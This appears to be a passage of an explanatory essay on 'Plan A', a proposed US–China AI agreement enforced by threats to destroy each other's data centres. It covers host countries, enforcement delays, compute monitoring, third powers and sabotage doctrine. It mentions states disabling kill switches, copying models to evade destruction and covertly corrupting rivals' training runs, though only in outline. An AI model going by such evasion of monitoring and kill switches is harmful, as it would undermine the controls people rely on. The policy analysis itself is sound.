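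Under Plan A, only the two great powers could back the agreement with a threat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The post calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. If the two powers later withdrew the benefits, the observers would have no threat of their own to use.

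Kokotajlo imagines a stronger position for the hosts. In return for its land, Mongolia could ask to see what happens inside the data centres and to own some of them. But he adds that if one country refuses, the two powers can pick another, so several candidates might have to compete. Hosting would also carry an unusual danger, with much of the immediate risk falling on Mongolians, because Chinese forces would be expected to enter Mongolia if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than missile strikes near Washington, though he admits it still could.

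### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that destruction would come fast enough. It estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the plan's assumption, each tenfold increase makes AI's rapid self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before this growth might take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Before the process finished, China would have to notice that the United States had broken the deal, decide what to do and act. The United States might meanwhile have copied its best model elsewhere, disabled the switches and sent troops to defend the data centres.

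Kokotajlo relies partly on early detection. He estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI would be in large data centres, where each side could see what the other was doing. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. But inspectors would have to keep up with an opponent that could use millions of AI systems to look for gaps.

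Forethought's greatest concern is that the victim of a violation might not want to retaliate. The threat of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would discourage the victim from enforcing the deal, because China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the other side could otherwise rebuild quickly. Forethought suggests that AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

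Adding a third power makes the system harder to design. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. Neither the US nor China could then destroy all of Europe's data centres alone, and Europe could join with one of them to break the deal. A system that works only with two powers has no obvious place for Brazil or India as equals.

Complete destruction would also set back countries that had done nothing wrong. According to the plan's figures, as Forethought reports them, countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the world's AI computing power in 2040. If everyone fell back on the older chips kept in reserve, those countries would have only 12%, and the United States would have 80%.

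*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review on a discussion forum, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents argue about a risky training method until one gives way. The review adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might also trigger the destruction to gain an economic advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that research transparency and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better structure.

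Someone else in the same discussion argued that governments able to carry out such a plan could always choose a version that kept more power for themselves. This may be the most serious objection for excluded states. The plan would spread AI widely, but its threats protect the United States and China from each other and give neither a reason to keep sharing with everyone else. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%.

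### Sabotage without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to sabotage a leading AI project, which they could do without a treaty and could begin by secretly corrupting its training runs. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

Few excluded states could take part, because they would need skilled hackers or long-range weapons, and good enough intelligence to know when to act. China and Russia have all of these to some degree, and a few other countries might manage a serious cyber attack. Most could only hope that a stronger state acted at the right moment and for reasons that suited them. Forethought's plan would also take this option away from states that accepted its benefits, since a cyber attack on a member disqualifies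 a country from good standing.

Sabotage might prevent domination, but like a kill switch, it could not make the founder share its profits or models. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* considers deterrence by sabotage unrealistic and warns that the race to develop AI gives states more reason to strike first. It recommends making AI systems harder to disable. A rival that believed it had only a few weeks left to act might attack on weak evidence, and the founder might not know whether the attack was limited sabotage or the start of a war.

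Forethought's proposal to spread data centres among the founders would make the consortium harder to disable, but would also make an attack more dangerous. A strike on a data centre in Germany or Canada would be an attack on a NATO member, and several nuclear powers would have to decide how to respond.
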